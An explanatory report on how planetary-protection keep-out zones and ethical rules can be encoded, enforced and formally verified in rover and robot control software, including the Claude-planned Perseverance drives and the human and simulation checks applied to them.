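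Much of the planetary protection work is finished by launch, when the spore counts are on file. After that, a Category IVa Mars rover must still stay out of special regions. To draw a keep-out zone around a possible special region, scientists would have to decide which visible features count as evidence, how far damp ground might extend beyond the last visible streak, and whether to include doubtful patches. The planner receives only the resulting polygon, so any uncertainty about what is inside is lost unless someone records it with the coordinates.

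### The planner's test

A rover never knows exactly where it is, and it cannot stop instantly. To keep it out of a zone, the planner can reject any path that does not satisfy the following condition at every point:

d ≥ kσ + s

The rover's estimated distance from the nearest edge of the zone is d, and its stopping distance is s. σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of its position error, which measures how large the error typically is, and k is the number of standard deviations people want the rover to allow for.

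The numbers in this example do not come from any mission. Suppose the rover has driven 400 m since it last fixed its position, and that its error is 2% of the distance driven. Then σ is 8 m. If k is 3 and s is 1 m, the margin is 3 × 8 + 1 = 25 m, and the planner rejects any path that brings the rover's estimated position closer than that.

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | 400 m | Measurement by the rover |
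| Error rate | 2% | Measurement in test drives |
| Position error, σ | 8 m | Calculation: 2% of 400 m |
| Stopping distance, s | 1 m | Measurement in braking tests |
| Multiplier, k | 3 | Moral choice about how much risk of entry to accept |
| Edge of the zone | A line on the map | Evidence about the ground, plus a moral choice about how much doubt justifies protection |

Measurement can't determine which k people should choose, but they can calculate the risk that each value implies. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), a rover at the limit of a 25 m margin, where k = 3, has about a 1 in 740 chance of being far enough off course to enter the zone. With k = 2, the margin shrinks to 17 m and the chance rises to 1 in 44. Reducing the chance to 1 in 10,000 requires a k of about 3.7, which gives a margin of 31 m.

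The choice of k also depends on how many approaches the risk covers. If the chance of entry is 1 in 740 for one approach, the chance of at least one entry over 100 independent approaches is about 1 in 8. Keeping the total risk for all 100 at 1 in 740 would require a k of about 4.2 and a margin of about 35 m. A standard that specified k without saying whether the risk was per drive or per mission would leave the level of protection largely undecided.

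A robot may also enter a zone without contaminating it. Suppose that 1 in 10 such zones could support growth, and that 1 in 100 entries would leave behind an organism that multiplied. With k = 2, the chance of contamination from one approach would be 1/44 × 1/10 × 1/100, or 1 in 44,000. Under a probabilistic rule like the one COSPAR's panel has endorsed, a team could use this calculation to defend the smaller margin. The team could then explore more freely, but the zone's safety would depend on two figures that nobody can measure well.

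A rover driving parallel to an edge 30 m away would pass the test for 483 m and then fail, although it had come no closer, because its position error would have grown too large. It would have to turn away or measure its position again, as Perseverance can now do by matching its pictures to a map made from orbit. The map has errors too. If the edge of the zone is uncertain by 6 m, and this error is independent of the rover's 8 m position error, the combined σ is √(8² + 6²) = 10 m and the margin becomes 31 m.

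### Possible wet slopes near Curiosity

NASA faced a version of this problem in 2016, when its Curiosity rover was about to climb Mount Sharp in Gale Crater. Images from orbit showed dark streaks on some of the slopes. Scientists call such streaks recurring slope lineae if they appear, fade and return with the seasons, and many then thought salty water might cause them. Scientific American reported 452 possible cases across Mars.

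Curiosity was only partly sterilized, according to Universe Today's *Curiosity Rover’s Proximity To Possible Water Raises Planetary Protection Concerns*, and NASA's Planetary Protection Office had to judge the risk. The rover might have been able to reach two possible water sites. JPL's *NASA Weighs Use of Rover to Image Potential Mars Water Sites* says NASA was considering photographing them from miles away. Repeated pictures could show whether the streaks changed with the seasons and help rule out dry avalanches. When asked how close the rover could safely go, NASA's planetary protection officer, Catharine Conley, gave no distance but said this was "exactly the question that needs to be addressed early in the process", according to Solar Daily. The scientists had little reason to press for a closer approach because they were mainly interested in rocks about three billion years old. Curiosity's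 project scientist, Ashwin Vasavada, told Scientific American that the team was looking for ancient water and "not the ten-day-old water".

The evidence for water near the rover was already weak. In 2015, Colin Dundas and Alfred McEwen reported that repeated images of the mountain showed dozens of narrow streaks at one location, but the streaks had faded and had not returned in later Martian years. They confirmed no recurring slope lineae anywhere in Gale Crater, according to the space journalist Leonard David. They also noted that specialists advise treating such streaks as potential special regions. Researchers have since suggested that similar streaks elsewhere on Mars are not wet either and could be flowing sand (Universe Today, *These Streaks on Mars Could be Flowing Sand, not Water*).

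Nobody had measured temperature or water activity in the streaks, so COSPAR's limits of −28°C and 0.5 could not settle the matter. NASA had to rely on a visible sign and a presumption in favour of caution. That seems to me the right way to handle doubt, but it worked partly because people had months to think and the rover did nothing without them. A planner that chooses its own route needs a rule, set in advance, on whether the keep-out zone includes potential special regions.

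### Apollo distances and "due regard"

Some rules need hardly any translation into checks a robot can run. To protect its historic sites on the Moon, NASA (2011) recommends that visitors, human or robotic, stay at least 75 m from the Apollo 11 lander and 225 m from Apollo 17's. It also defines terms such as "artifact boundary" and "exclusion zone". Discover's *Preserving the Moon Landings for Posterity* explains that the 75 m radius takes in all the Apollo 11 hardware and every footprint that Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin left. The Apollo 17 radius is larger because that crew had a car and covered much more ground.

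A programmer needs only the coordinates of the lander and the radius of the circle around it. A rover with the errors in the example above would have to keep its estimated position at least 100 m from the Apollo 11 lander, which is the 75 m radius plus 25 m for error. People settled the moral questions of which objects matter and how much ground around them to protect before anyone wrote the code.

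NASA's distances were precise but not mandatory, as The Christian Science Monitor's *NASA asks future moon explorers to keep away from Apollo landing site* pointed out at the time. They have since gained some force in the United States, where a 2020 law directed NASA to hold its contractors and partners to them, according to *NASA study calls for Apollo site protection among lunar surface ops policies*. A foreign mission with no ties to NASA can still ignore them. The treaty duty to avoid "harmful contamination" binds every member state but includes no number for a rover to check.

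Article IX also contains a duty that cannot be translated into a rule a robot can check. States must conduct their activities in space "with due regard to the corresponding interests of all other States Parties". A robot cannot measure those interests, because they depend on other states' plans, which may be secret or may change during the mission. How much regard is "due" also depends on how important each side's activity is. Suppose two rovers are sent to the same sunlit ridge near the Moon's south pole, and one parks there for a month to charge its batteries. Whether this shows due regard depends on whether the other rover had anywhere else to go and whether that rover's owners had told anyone it was coming.

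People can derive some checkable rules from the phrase "due regard." Two operators might agree that neither will drive within 200 m of the other's equipment, and the planner could then treat that circle as a keep-out zone. NASA's *Lunar Landing and Operations Policy Analysis* (2022) discusses such safety zones and suggests that missions consider carrying cameras or other sensors that could detect someone else operating nearby. But a rover that stays outside every agreed zone can still block the only easy route up a crater wall. Obeying the zones would be evidence of due regard, but the people in charge would still have to judge whether the rover met the rest of the duty. A standard should probably state this limit so that operators don't claim their software complies with the whole duty.

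### When a precise rule misses its purpose

The more exact a rule is, the more likely a robot is to follow it perfectly and still do the damage it was meant to prevent. For example, a lunar lander's exhaust throws dust and rock across the surface at high speed. *Protecting the Apollo Sites*, from the University of Central Florida, warns that landing 2 km from an Apollo site reduces the damage but does not eliminate it, and that the damage accumulates with every visit. Ten missions could each respect a 2 km limit and together wear away the site it protects. No single lander's software could detect the problem, because the relevant number is the total damage from all the missions.

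A map can also be wrong. A larger σ accounts for outlines that are a few metres off, but no value of k will help if the map omits a damp patch, because the planner calculates distance from the mapped edges. The science can also change after the code is finished. NASA's *Protecting Special Regions on Mars* (2016) describes a paper that called for a new definition of special regions because biologists had learned more about organisms on Earth. Curiosity's streaks now seem likely to be dry sand, so a permanent keep-out zone around them would probably be unnecessary.

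It is better to write precise rules that people expect to revise than to keep the rules vague and trust judgement. Vague rules have some appeal when a planetary protection officer is available, but a robot's planning software cannot apply them, so a programmer would end up choosing the numbers without telling anyone. COSPAR already writes rules with revision in mind. Its limits for life include margins, and it warns that requirements can change as new results come in. Revision is slow, though. *Planetary Protection Knowledge Gap Closure Enabling Crewed Missions to Mars* (Spry et al., 2024) describes a series of meetings, starting in 2016, to fill the knowledge gaps that prevented numerical rules for missions with astronauts.

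Each zone on the robot's map could carry a short record of what it protects, the evidence for it, the version of the policy behind it, who approved it and when they must review it. A zone around a doubtful streak might need review every Martian year, after a new set of images, while one around the Apollo 11 footprints might need it only when somebody plans a visit. The record would take up a few lines of data and let a later team see whether a zone protects possible microbes or only the rover, and so whether they may waive it.

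Review dates and margins work only for hazards that somebody already suspects. A rover that drills into wet soil in the middle of a region marked dry would pass every test in this section. To cover that case, people would have to add a rule that stops the rover when its instruments contradict the map, and decide in advance which readings count as a contradiction.

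## Where the constraint sits in the control software

A distance test protects a zone only if some part of the robot's software runs it at the right moment and can overrule the part that chose the route. Researchers have arranged this in several ways, and the differences matter most when every available action does some harm.

Suppose a rover works beside astronauts on Mars. It has stopped on a narrow track, with ground that might hold life on its left and another team's weather station on its right. Its operators want it to study a rock on the left. The software can choose between three actions:

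- **Left:** drive onto the ground that might hold life.
- **Right:** drive over the weather station's power cable.
- **Stay:** remain on the track.

Staying normally harms nobody. But if an astronaut's suit alarm sounds further up the track while the rover is blocking the quickest way to the airlock, every action breaks a rule. Left risks contamination, Right damages someone else's equipment, and Stay delays a person who may be running out of air.

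### A filter that vetoes plans

The simplest design puts a filter between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. In 2009, Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described a prototype for armed drones, which they tested in simulation. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) reports that researchers generally credit the prototype as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

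Whenever the drone's controller proposed using lethal force, the governor intercepted the command. It turned the sensor data into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark", and compared them with a list of prohibitions and obligations. If the attack broke a prohibition or no obligation required it, the governor blocked it and reported the reason so the planner could try something else. In one simulation, the controller proposed attacking soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark.

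On the quiet day, a filter of this kind would reject Left and Right, and the rover would stay, however valuable the rock.

People have to write all the rules by hand, as well as the code that turns sensor readings into statements. Arkin's team stored each rule with its legal origin and a description in ordinary language, and a map could keep a similar record for each keep-out zone. A filter made of prohibitions allows any harmful action that nobody thought to prohibit.

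In the alarm scenario, the filter rejects all three of the rover's possible actions. A drone whose filter rejects every action doesn't fire and continues its mission, which is usually the right default for a weapon. The rover would stand still by default and block the astronaut, although nobody had judged this to be the least bad option. Designers could write a different default for alarms, but they would then be ranking the harms, which a pure filter does not do.

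A sensor error can lead the filter to approve a path that enters protected ground. If the rover is 3 m further left than its software calculates, for example, the path may appear to miss that ground. Arkin's team assumed that a drone could identify its targets accurately, and their test scenarios supplied the necessary information in advance. As a safeguard, they prevented the drone from attacking a target if the certainty of its identification fell below a set threshold. A rover could similarly stay off ground it cannot classify, provided that doing so is safe.

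Arkin told Robohub that he intended the architecture to work beyond weapons. His group later adapted it for a robot that monitors conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The disease can take away control of the facial muscles, so caregivers may miss or misread what a patient feels. The robot responds to cues such as raised voices with a remark or a gesture. This version can start an action as well as veto one, which a robot with duties must be able to do.

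### Simulating the consequences

Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built the consequence engine, which simulates every available action and compares the results. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, explain its logic with the example of a person walking towards a hole. An outcome scores 0 if the person stays safe, 4 if they are in a collision and 10 if they fall into the hole. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine permits the robot's normal safe actions. Otherwise, it permits only the actions with the lowest score for the person. The robot may therefore bump into someone on purpose to keep them out of the hole.

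Dennis and colleagues wrote a version with an order of priority. It keeps the actions that are best for whoever comes first in the order, discards the rest, and repeats the comparison for whoever comes next. Suppose the rover's designers put astronauts first, possible life second and other teams' equipment third, and that the simulation gives these invented scores on the bad day:

| Action | Astronaut | Possible life | Other team's equipment |
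|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Stay | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The engine first discards Stay, because the other two actions are better for the astronaut. It then discards Left, because Right is better for any life in the ground, so the rover drives over the cable. On the quiet day, Stay would score 0 in every column and the engine would choose it.

The engine always produces an answer if it has at least one action to consider, but a strict order of priority can produce bad ones. Suppose a boulder blocks the way to the right, and staying would delay the astronaut by only a few seconds, for a score of 1. The engine would still choose Left, because 0 is better than 1, and would risk contaminating a habitat to avoid that short delay. Adding up the scores would prevent this mistake, since Left would total 10 and Stay only 1. But adding can also produce bad answers. If the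 designers had scored the delay in the table at 3 instead of 10, the engine would choose Stay over Right, and the rover would delay the astronaut to protect a cable.

People must supply the scores, the order of priority, the simulator and a way of listing possible actions. The engine can't choose an action that isn't listed. Winfield's first version considered every action on a grid of possible positions, while a later one sampled only a few. Dennis and Fisher reported in 2018 that the Bristol researchers were working on an engine that could request more options if none of the first ones was good enough.

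In the original trials, small wheeled robots played the humans, and the robot with the engine tried to turn them away from a hole by moving towards them. It succeeded every time with one "human". With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The results depended partly on noise and on whether the robot had time to reach both.

In these trials, a motion-capture system in the laboratory tracked the robot's position, and a Mars rover would not have one. If a rover's sensors placed the astronaut on the wrong side of the rover, the simulation would show a clear path to the airlock and give Stay a score of 0. The simulation also depends on assumptions about how people move, and an injured astronaut may not walk as the designers expected.

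### Ranking plans by the principles they break

ETHAN, a 2016 system by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, compares named principles instead of scores. It is built around an agent whose beliefs, goals and plans are separate statements that an engineer can read. In normal conditions, the agent follows procedures that engineers have already checked. In exceptional conditions, it can request new plans from a planner, each labeled with the principles it would break. The agent then chooses between the plans using a ranking that people have written for that kind of situation.

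Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, give the formal definitions. The expression Eφ means that the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow φ to be false. An ethical policy is a finite set of such principles with a total order, so for any two of them people must have decided which is worse to break, or that they are equally bad. The rover's policy could contain three principles, with the worst to break first:

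1. E(the astronaut's way is clear)
2. E(the possible habitat is undisturbed)
3. E(other teams' equipment is intact)

On the bad day, Stay breaks the first principle, Left breaks the second and Right breaks the third, so the agent chooses Right. If a boulder blocked the way to the right, the agent would choose Left.

ETHAN's designers had this kind of situation in mind. In their test cases, which involved uncrewed aircraft, they labelled each plan with the collisions it would cause and the rules of the air it would break. They proved that the agent broke a principle only when every other available plan was worse. However, ETHAN records only whether a plan breaks a principle, not by how much. A one-second delay and a ten-minute delay both break the first principle above, unless someone rewrites it to allow short delays. The order of the principles also doesn't settle whether damaging four weather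 stations is worse than disturbing one patch of ground, so people have to add a rule for comparing combinations.

Writing the principles and the ranking takes less work than producing the labels. The software has to determine, for example, that the path to the left would disturb a possible habitat. Dennis and Fisher found that the published case studies of machine ethics either used very simple methods for this or supplied the answers in advance. They proposed giving each ethical feature its own evidence module and having a single "ethical arbiter" apply the ranking. On a rover, one module might estimate the risk of contamination while another tracked the astronauts. Engineers could then update the contamination module when COSPAR changed its policy, without changing the ranking.

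If a sensor error gives the agent a false belief, the agent will choose just as badly as the other designs would. The advantage is that engineers can later read in the log that the agent believed no alarm was sounding.

Readable rules can still contain mistakes that are easy to miss. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home they helped to program, which had to evacuate people during a fire at night. The system followed the principle of double effect, an idea from Catholic theology. Among other conditions, the principle forbids using something bad as a means to something good. The programmers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. People needed the lights to see their way out, so turning them on counted as a bad means to a good end, and the system did not evacuate the house.

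The numbers seemed harmless, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved them. The same principle could stop a rover from clearing the track for the astronaut if its designers assigned a small negative value to running the motors because it drains the battery.

Later work has combined these designs. In one system that Dennis and Fisher describe, a planner suggests points where a robot could intercept a person heading for danger, a simulator predicts what would happen at each, and an agent ranks the suggestions using Asimov's laws.

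### The safety cage

The *Machine learning handbook* (2024), a guidance document from the European space standards body ECSS, recommends surrounding a learned component with a safety cage to deal with bad outputs. The cage is conventional software, and sometimes hardware, that limits what the component can affect.

Engineers first list the ways the component could fail and identify the catastrophic states. They then define safety invariants, conditions that keep the system out of those states as long as they hold. Warning states lie between the safe states and the catastrophic ones, and leave the cage time to intervene. An intervention can be an inhibition, which prevents a change, or an action, which forces one.

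The handbook's main example is a lunar lander that uses a learned model to estimate its height and decide when to fire its engines. The lander would waste fuel if it fired them too early and crash if it fired them too late. The cage could calculate the height by a conventional method at the same time and check whether the incoming measurements resemble the model's training data. If the two heights disagree and the measurements don't resemble the training data, the lander could use the conventional estimate, even though it is normally less precise.

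For the rover on the track, the catastrophic state would be a wheel on the ground that might hold life, and a warning state might be a wheel within a metre of that ground. If a learned planner chose Left on the quiet day, the cage would lock the steering or apply the brakes at the warning line, without having to compare Left with anything else.

People must supply the list of failures, the invariants, the warning thresholds, the interventions and any back-up software. The thresholds are difficult to set because strict ones prevent useful work and loose ones may trigger an intervention too late.

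In an emergency, a cage that only protects the ground and the cable would leave the rover blocking the astronaut. Adding a rule that forces the rover off the track when an alarm sounds would conflict with the inhibitions. The rover might start, brake and start again unless someone had decided which rule takes priority. ECSS warns that even a successful switch to back-up software can take a system through other unsafe states during the switch. A cage for a robot that works near people probably needs a ranking like ETHAN's for cases where it can't prevent every harm.

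The safety cage handles sensor errors better than the other designs because engineers build it assuming something will fail. For example, it can use majority voting among three sensors. In another of the handbook's examples, a spacecraft approaching a target estimates its distance with a learned model. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements with a model of motion, calculates a range of plausible distances, and an estimate outside that range triggers an alarm. But extra sensors don't help with an error they all share, or with a zone that is missing from the map.

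The handbook advises against using one learned model to make up for the faults of another ("Do not mitigate ML with more ML"). It also predicts that better verification methods will eventually let engineers remove the cages around learned components. Removing them may make sense for a lander's height estimate, but a separate check would still be useful for an ethical constraint, because outsiders can read the rule without understanding the model.

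### Training, instructions and separate checks

The filter, the consequence engine and the ranking agent all need explicit rules, scores or labels. A learned planner's principles are not written in any line of its code, so developers can try to instil them through training or instructions.

Nallur describes a proposal to teach ethics through reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. Designers would not have to commit to an ethical theory, but they would still have to define the reward, and the robot could learn only from what it can observe. That limit is a serious problem for preventing contamination, because a rover would probably not detect bacteria it carried into Martian soil. Its training would therefore depend on penalties in a simulation that people had designed.

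Software can also learn rules that people can read. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson's GenEth system learned from ethicists' judgements on particular cases and produced an explicit principle for choosing between two actions. Dennis and Fisher write that engineers can apply existing verification methods to a system that learns explicit rules, but that a purely learned system gives only probabilistic results, based on strong assumptions.

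Some models now accept ordinary language, so a constraint can be written as an instruction. *OWLS* (Ku, Tevere and colleagues, 2026) gives a written description of ground that a rover can cross to a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. The model scores every pixel of a camera image, other software turns the scores into a map of speeds, and a separate planner finds the quickest path. The team tested it on a real rover and on simulated Mars and Moon rovers.

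OWLS is meant to keep a rover off difficult ground, but an operator could also describe dark, damp soil as ground to avoid. This would not create a hard constraint. Suppose the model gave the damp soil a tenth of the normal speed. Crossing 5 m of it would take as long as driving 50 m on good ground, so the planner would cross the soil whenever the way round was more than 50 m long. To rule out a crossing, engineers would have to block those parts of the map in separate code.

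Developers can combine training with a check. ECSS recommends also using the safety cage's rules during training, for example by penalizing the model for outputs near the cage's limits. The penalty is only a weighted term in the training loss, and the cage still enforces the limit.

Combining training with a check works best when the two fail for different reasons. For illustration, suppose training reduces the share of routes that enter a protected zone from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and the check misses 1 in 1,000 of those routes. If the failures are independent, training reduces the chance that a bad route gets through from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. But if both rely on a map that leaves out the zone, the check will miss every bad route, and the chance will be 1 in 1,000.

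A separate check is better for any rule that people can state exactly, such as a keep-out zone. Training is better when they can't, for example when a model has to recognize a strange crust on a rock as possibly alive. A sensible compromise would be to let the learned component add restrictions but never remove them. It could stop the rover in front of the crust, for instance, but could not authorize it to enter a keep-out zone. In an emergency, though, an unnecessary stop could endanger an astronaut, so a robot near people would need an exception.

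*Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) describes a model that learned from about 500 Martian days of Perseverance's driving to estimate how easily a rover can cross the ground ahead. The model passes its estimates to ENav, the rover's conventional path planner, and the team has tested the combination on a similar rover on Earth. Because ENav still chooses the path, engineers could add keep-out zones to the planner without retraining the model.

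### Perseverance's AI-planned drives

In December 2025, Perseverance made the first AI-planned drives on another world. Anthropic's Claude, running on Earth, planned the route. According to JPL, it analysed images and terrain slopes measured from orbit, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions.

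Anthropic says that JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude built the route out of ten-metre segments, criticized its own work and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format NASA developed for its earlier Mars rovers. The self-criticism may have improved the route, but it was not an independent check, because the same model could repeat its mistakes.

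A simulation and human engineers provided the independent checks. The engineers ran the commands through JPL's "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. The simulation tested whether the commands were compatible with the flight software, calculated where the rover would be and predicted hazards along the way. The engineers also reviewed the route and made minor changes. In one narrow corridor, ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on both sides more clearly, so the drivers divided that part of the route more finely.

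JPL's announcement describes the route as created "without the input of human route planners". That phrase fits the first draft better than the final commands, because the drivers changed the route and engineers had supplied the background material.

Perseverance drove 210 m on 8 December and 246 m on 10 December. Anthropic, which is advertising its own product, reports that JPL's engineers expect using a language model to plan routes to halve the planning time. The drives show that a language model can produce a usable route when people check it, but two short drives are little evidence of how often it would make a serious mistake.

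The checks that JPL and Anthropic describe concern the rover's safety and whether the commands would work. Engineers could use the same process to protect a possible habitat by comparing each simulated position with the edges of the keep-out zones. This would work equally well whether a person or a language model planned the route.

The rover's exact path can still change after the waypoints are approved. JPL's reconstruction of the second drive shows the rover evaluating several possible paths as it moved. If it steers round a rock between two approved waypoints, it could enter a zone that the planned route avoided. The onboard navigation software therefore needs the same keep-out zones as the simulation on Earth, and it has to check its path against them after the last change.

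AI-planned routes do not seem to be the normal method yet. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) still describes rover planners on Earth choosing the waypoints and the rover finding its way between them.

Matt Wallace, who manages JPL's Exploration Systems Office, would like to see AI systems on rovers and other vehicles as well as on Earth. A model on a rover could replan a route without waiting for the next contact, but engineers could no longer review the new route before the rover drove it. A distance test is simple enough to run on board, but the full simulation probably isn't. No onboard check could replace the drivers who noticed something in photographs the model had never seen.

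## What verification can prove

Verification checks a system against a stated rule. Engineers can sometimes use it to prove mathematically that software follows an ethical constraint, but they can't prove in the same way that a rover's map is right or that its wheels will go where the software sends them.

### Four ways to check a robot

The most familiar method is testing. Engineers run the software in situations they choose and compare what it does with what it should do. Tests can use the real robot, including parts that nobody can describe mathematically, but a passed test is evidence only about the situations it covered.

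Model checking automatically searches every state of a system's model to see whether a stated property always holds. A state is a snapshot of everything in the model, such as a rover's position, its stored map and its next command. The search starts from the initial state and follows every possible next step, including every order in which events could happen, until it finds no new states. If it reaches a state that breaks the property, it prints the steps that led there. If it finds no such state, the property holds throughout the model. Just 30 yes-or-no variables allow over a billion states, so engineers simplify the model, and the search can't find a fault in a detail they left out. Some tools reduce this problem by checking the program itself. For example, *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) explains that *Agent Java PathFinder* (AJPF)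 checks the decision-making code that the robot will run.

Theorem proving derives a property from the code by logic, so it can cover infinitely many inputs. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer states what must be true before a procedure starts and what will be true when it ends. Each loop also needs an invariant, a condition that every pass through the loop preserves. An automatic prover then checks that the stated end conditions follow. The proof might show that a procedure never returns a path through a listed zone, however many paths it receives. The proof applies to the Dafny code, so if the robot runs a version in another language, somebody still has to show that the two versions match.

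A runtime monitor is software that checks a robot's behaviour against a stated rule while it operates. Because it checks only current behaviour, it needs little computing power and can catch conditions that the designers never modelled, but it can't predict whether the robot will break the rule later. In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022), a monitor for a "never" rule reports "satisfied so far" until the run ends or the robot breaks the rule. Monitors can also contain bugs. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026), co-written by a NASA contractor, addresses that problem with bisimulation, a way of proving that two systems match step by step.

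### Two forms of the same rule

Temporal logic adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. The symbol □ means "always", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". B stands for "the robot believes that", where a belief is just a statement stored in the robot's memory.

With these symbols, an engineer can write "the robot never enters a zone it believes forbidden" as

□ ¬(order(z) ∧ B forbidden(z))

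Here order(z) means that the software is carrying out an order to drive into zone z. This is the belief form of the rule. The world form, "the robot never enters a forbidden zone", is

□ ¬(cross(z) ∧ forbidden(z))

where cross(z) means that the wheels physically cross into the zone.

Everything in the belief form is inside the computer. A model checker can go through every combination of orders and stored beliefs, and if it finds no violation, the rule is proved for that software. The world form is about wheels and soil. To derive it from the belief form, engineers need two further statements:

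1. □ (forbidden(z) → B forbidden(z)). If a zone is forbidden, the robot believes that it is.
2. □ (cross(z) → order(z)). The wheels cross into a zone only when the software has ordered them to.

Suppose the wheels cross into a forbidden zone. By statement 2, the software was carrying out an order to go there. By statement 1, the robot believed the zone was forbidden. The belief form rules out that combination, so the crossing cannot happen.

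The logic is sound, but both statements can be false on Mars. Statement 1 fails if the map omits a damp patch and the sensors miss it. Statement 2 fails if the rover slides down a slope or is 30 m from its calculated position. Engineers can make such failures rare, for example by adding a margin for position error, but they can then only estimate the probability of failure, not prove that it won't happen.

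In a set of slides on verifying autonomous systems, Fisher writes that engineers verify "not what system does, but what it tries to do". Verifying this is still valuable, since a rover that tries to enter protected ground will eventually succeed. But a proof that a rover never tries to enter ground it believes is protected also holds for a rover with a blank map, because that rover believes nothing is forbidden. A standard that required only this proof would not make operators draw good maps.

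### Ethical choices in an unmanned aircraft

The main studies of ethical decision-making prove properties stated in terms of what the agent believes. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied model checking to an early version of ETHAN, the agent that ranks plans by the principles they break. After talking to a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot, they wrote three scenarios: the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway, it runs low on fuel with no safe place to land, and another aircraft approaches head-on and doesn't give way. They reported proofs for the third scenario.

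The Rules of the Air require the unmanned aircraft to turn right. If turning right fails, the agent requests more plans and receives three, each with a list of the principles it might break. Turning left breaks only the rule about turning right. Returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft, which the policy ranks as the worst outcome. An emergency landing carries the same risk, breaks a rule against low flying, and could hit something on the ground.

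The model checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment, so it covered every order in which the agent might try the plans and see them fail. In every order, the agent broke a principle only when its untried plans were no better. For each property, the checker searched 54 states in 21 to 25 seconds.

The search covered only 54 states, and the team left open how well the method scales. The researchers also supplied the three plans and their labels by hand. If turning left would have hit a second aircraft that no sensor had detected, the agent would still have followed its policy correctly. The later journal version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), claims in its abstract only that the agent picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

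### The human whom the engine did not save

The two forms diverged when Dennis and colleagues verified Winfield's consequence engine. They rebuilt the engine so that AJPF could check it and placed it in a simulated world of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. At every turn, each of two "humans" had a 50% chance of stepping towards the hole, while the robot could move to any square.

AJPF proved that the robot always reached its goal. It couldn't prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because one of them often did. The team instead proved a property of the robot's beliefs about each of the two humans. If the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen in.

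But when the team exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, the second human fell into the hole in about 72% of runs. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner. This often left the hole between the robot and the second human, so the robot had no safe path and the rule didn't apply. A rover could satisfy a similar rule about rescuing astronauts by parking where it can't reach them. A duty with a condition like this one probably needs a further rule about keeping the condition true.

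The model didn't match the laboratory trials either. In the trials, the robot often saved neither of the two humans, but in the model the first human never fell. The researchers attribute this mainly to the model's crude grid, which the robot could cross in one step.

They obtained their most general result by leaving out the environment. They gave the engine four abstract actions and had the model checker try every combination of four bad outcomes for each, which makes 65,536 cases. The engine selected an action that would put a human in the hole only if every other action would do so too. This shows that the engine applies its priorities correctly to whatever predictions it receives, but not that those predictions are accurate, which depends on the simulator.

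### A simulated Curiosity

No single verification method suits every part of a rover. In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) added a decision-making agent, which the real rover does not have, to a simulation of Curiosity. The agent drove between waypoints on a known map. It had to skip any waypoint with too much radiation and keep the arm and mast closed in strong wind. The team used a different verification tool for each part.

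| Part | Method | One property that the team checked |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making agent | Model checking of the program, with AJPF | If the rover sets off for waypoint A, it eventually believes that it is at A |
| Link between the agent and its surroundings | Theorem proving, with Dafny | The rover is never at waypoint B while the radiation there is too high |
| Messages to the wheels, arm and mast | Model checking of a separate model, with FDR4 | Every command to the arm eventually gets a result |
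| The simulation as it runs | Runtime monitor | Wind and radiation readings are positive, and the software classes conditions as "fine" when both are low |

The Dafny property closely resembles an ethical keep-out rule, but its "radiation" is a variable in a model rather than actual radiation. The runtime monitor partly addresses this by checking, during a run, whether incoming data fit the proof's assumptions. It would not detect a broken radiation sensor that kept giving plausible low readings.

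Cardoso and colleagues left it to later work to combine these results into one argument about the whole rover. Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues (2019) had already sketched a method in *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics*. Engineers write down what each component assumes about its input and guarantees about its output, then check that each guarantee covers the next component's assumption. For an example rover, the team counted which of three kinds of verification could apply to each of four components, and arrived at 9 out of 12, or "75%" confidence. That figure deserves little weight because testing was the only kind that could apply to the vision system, which a rover needs to recognise protected ground.

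Despite progress since then, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop of specialists, still describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved.

### What the hardware revealed

Unlike the work on the simulated Curiosity, the debris study by Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues used real hardware. A robot arm had to grasp a spent rocket motor and pull it closer. The researchers wrote 20 requirements in FRET, a NASA tool that translates restricted English into temporal logic. They proved in Dafny that the software chooses the best grasping point by its stated criteria, and built runtime monitors for eight of the requirements. According to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), a retrospective on the project, the system was almost complete when this work began.

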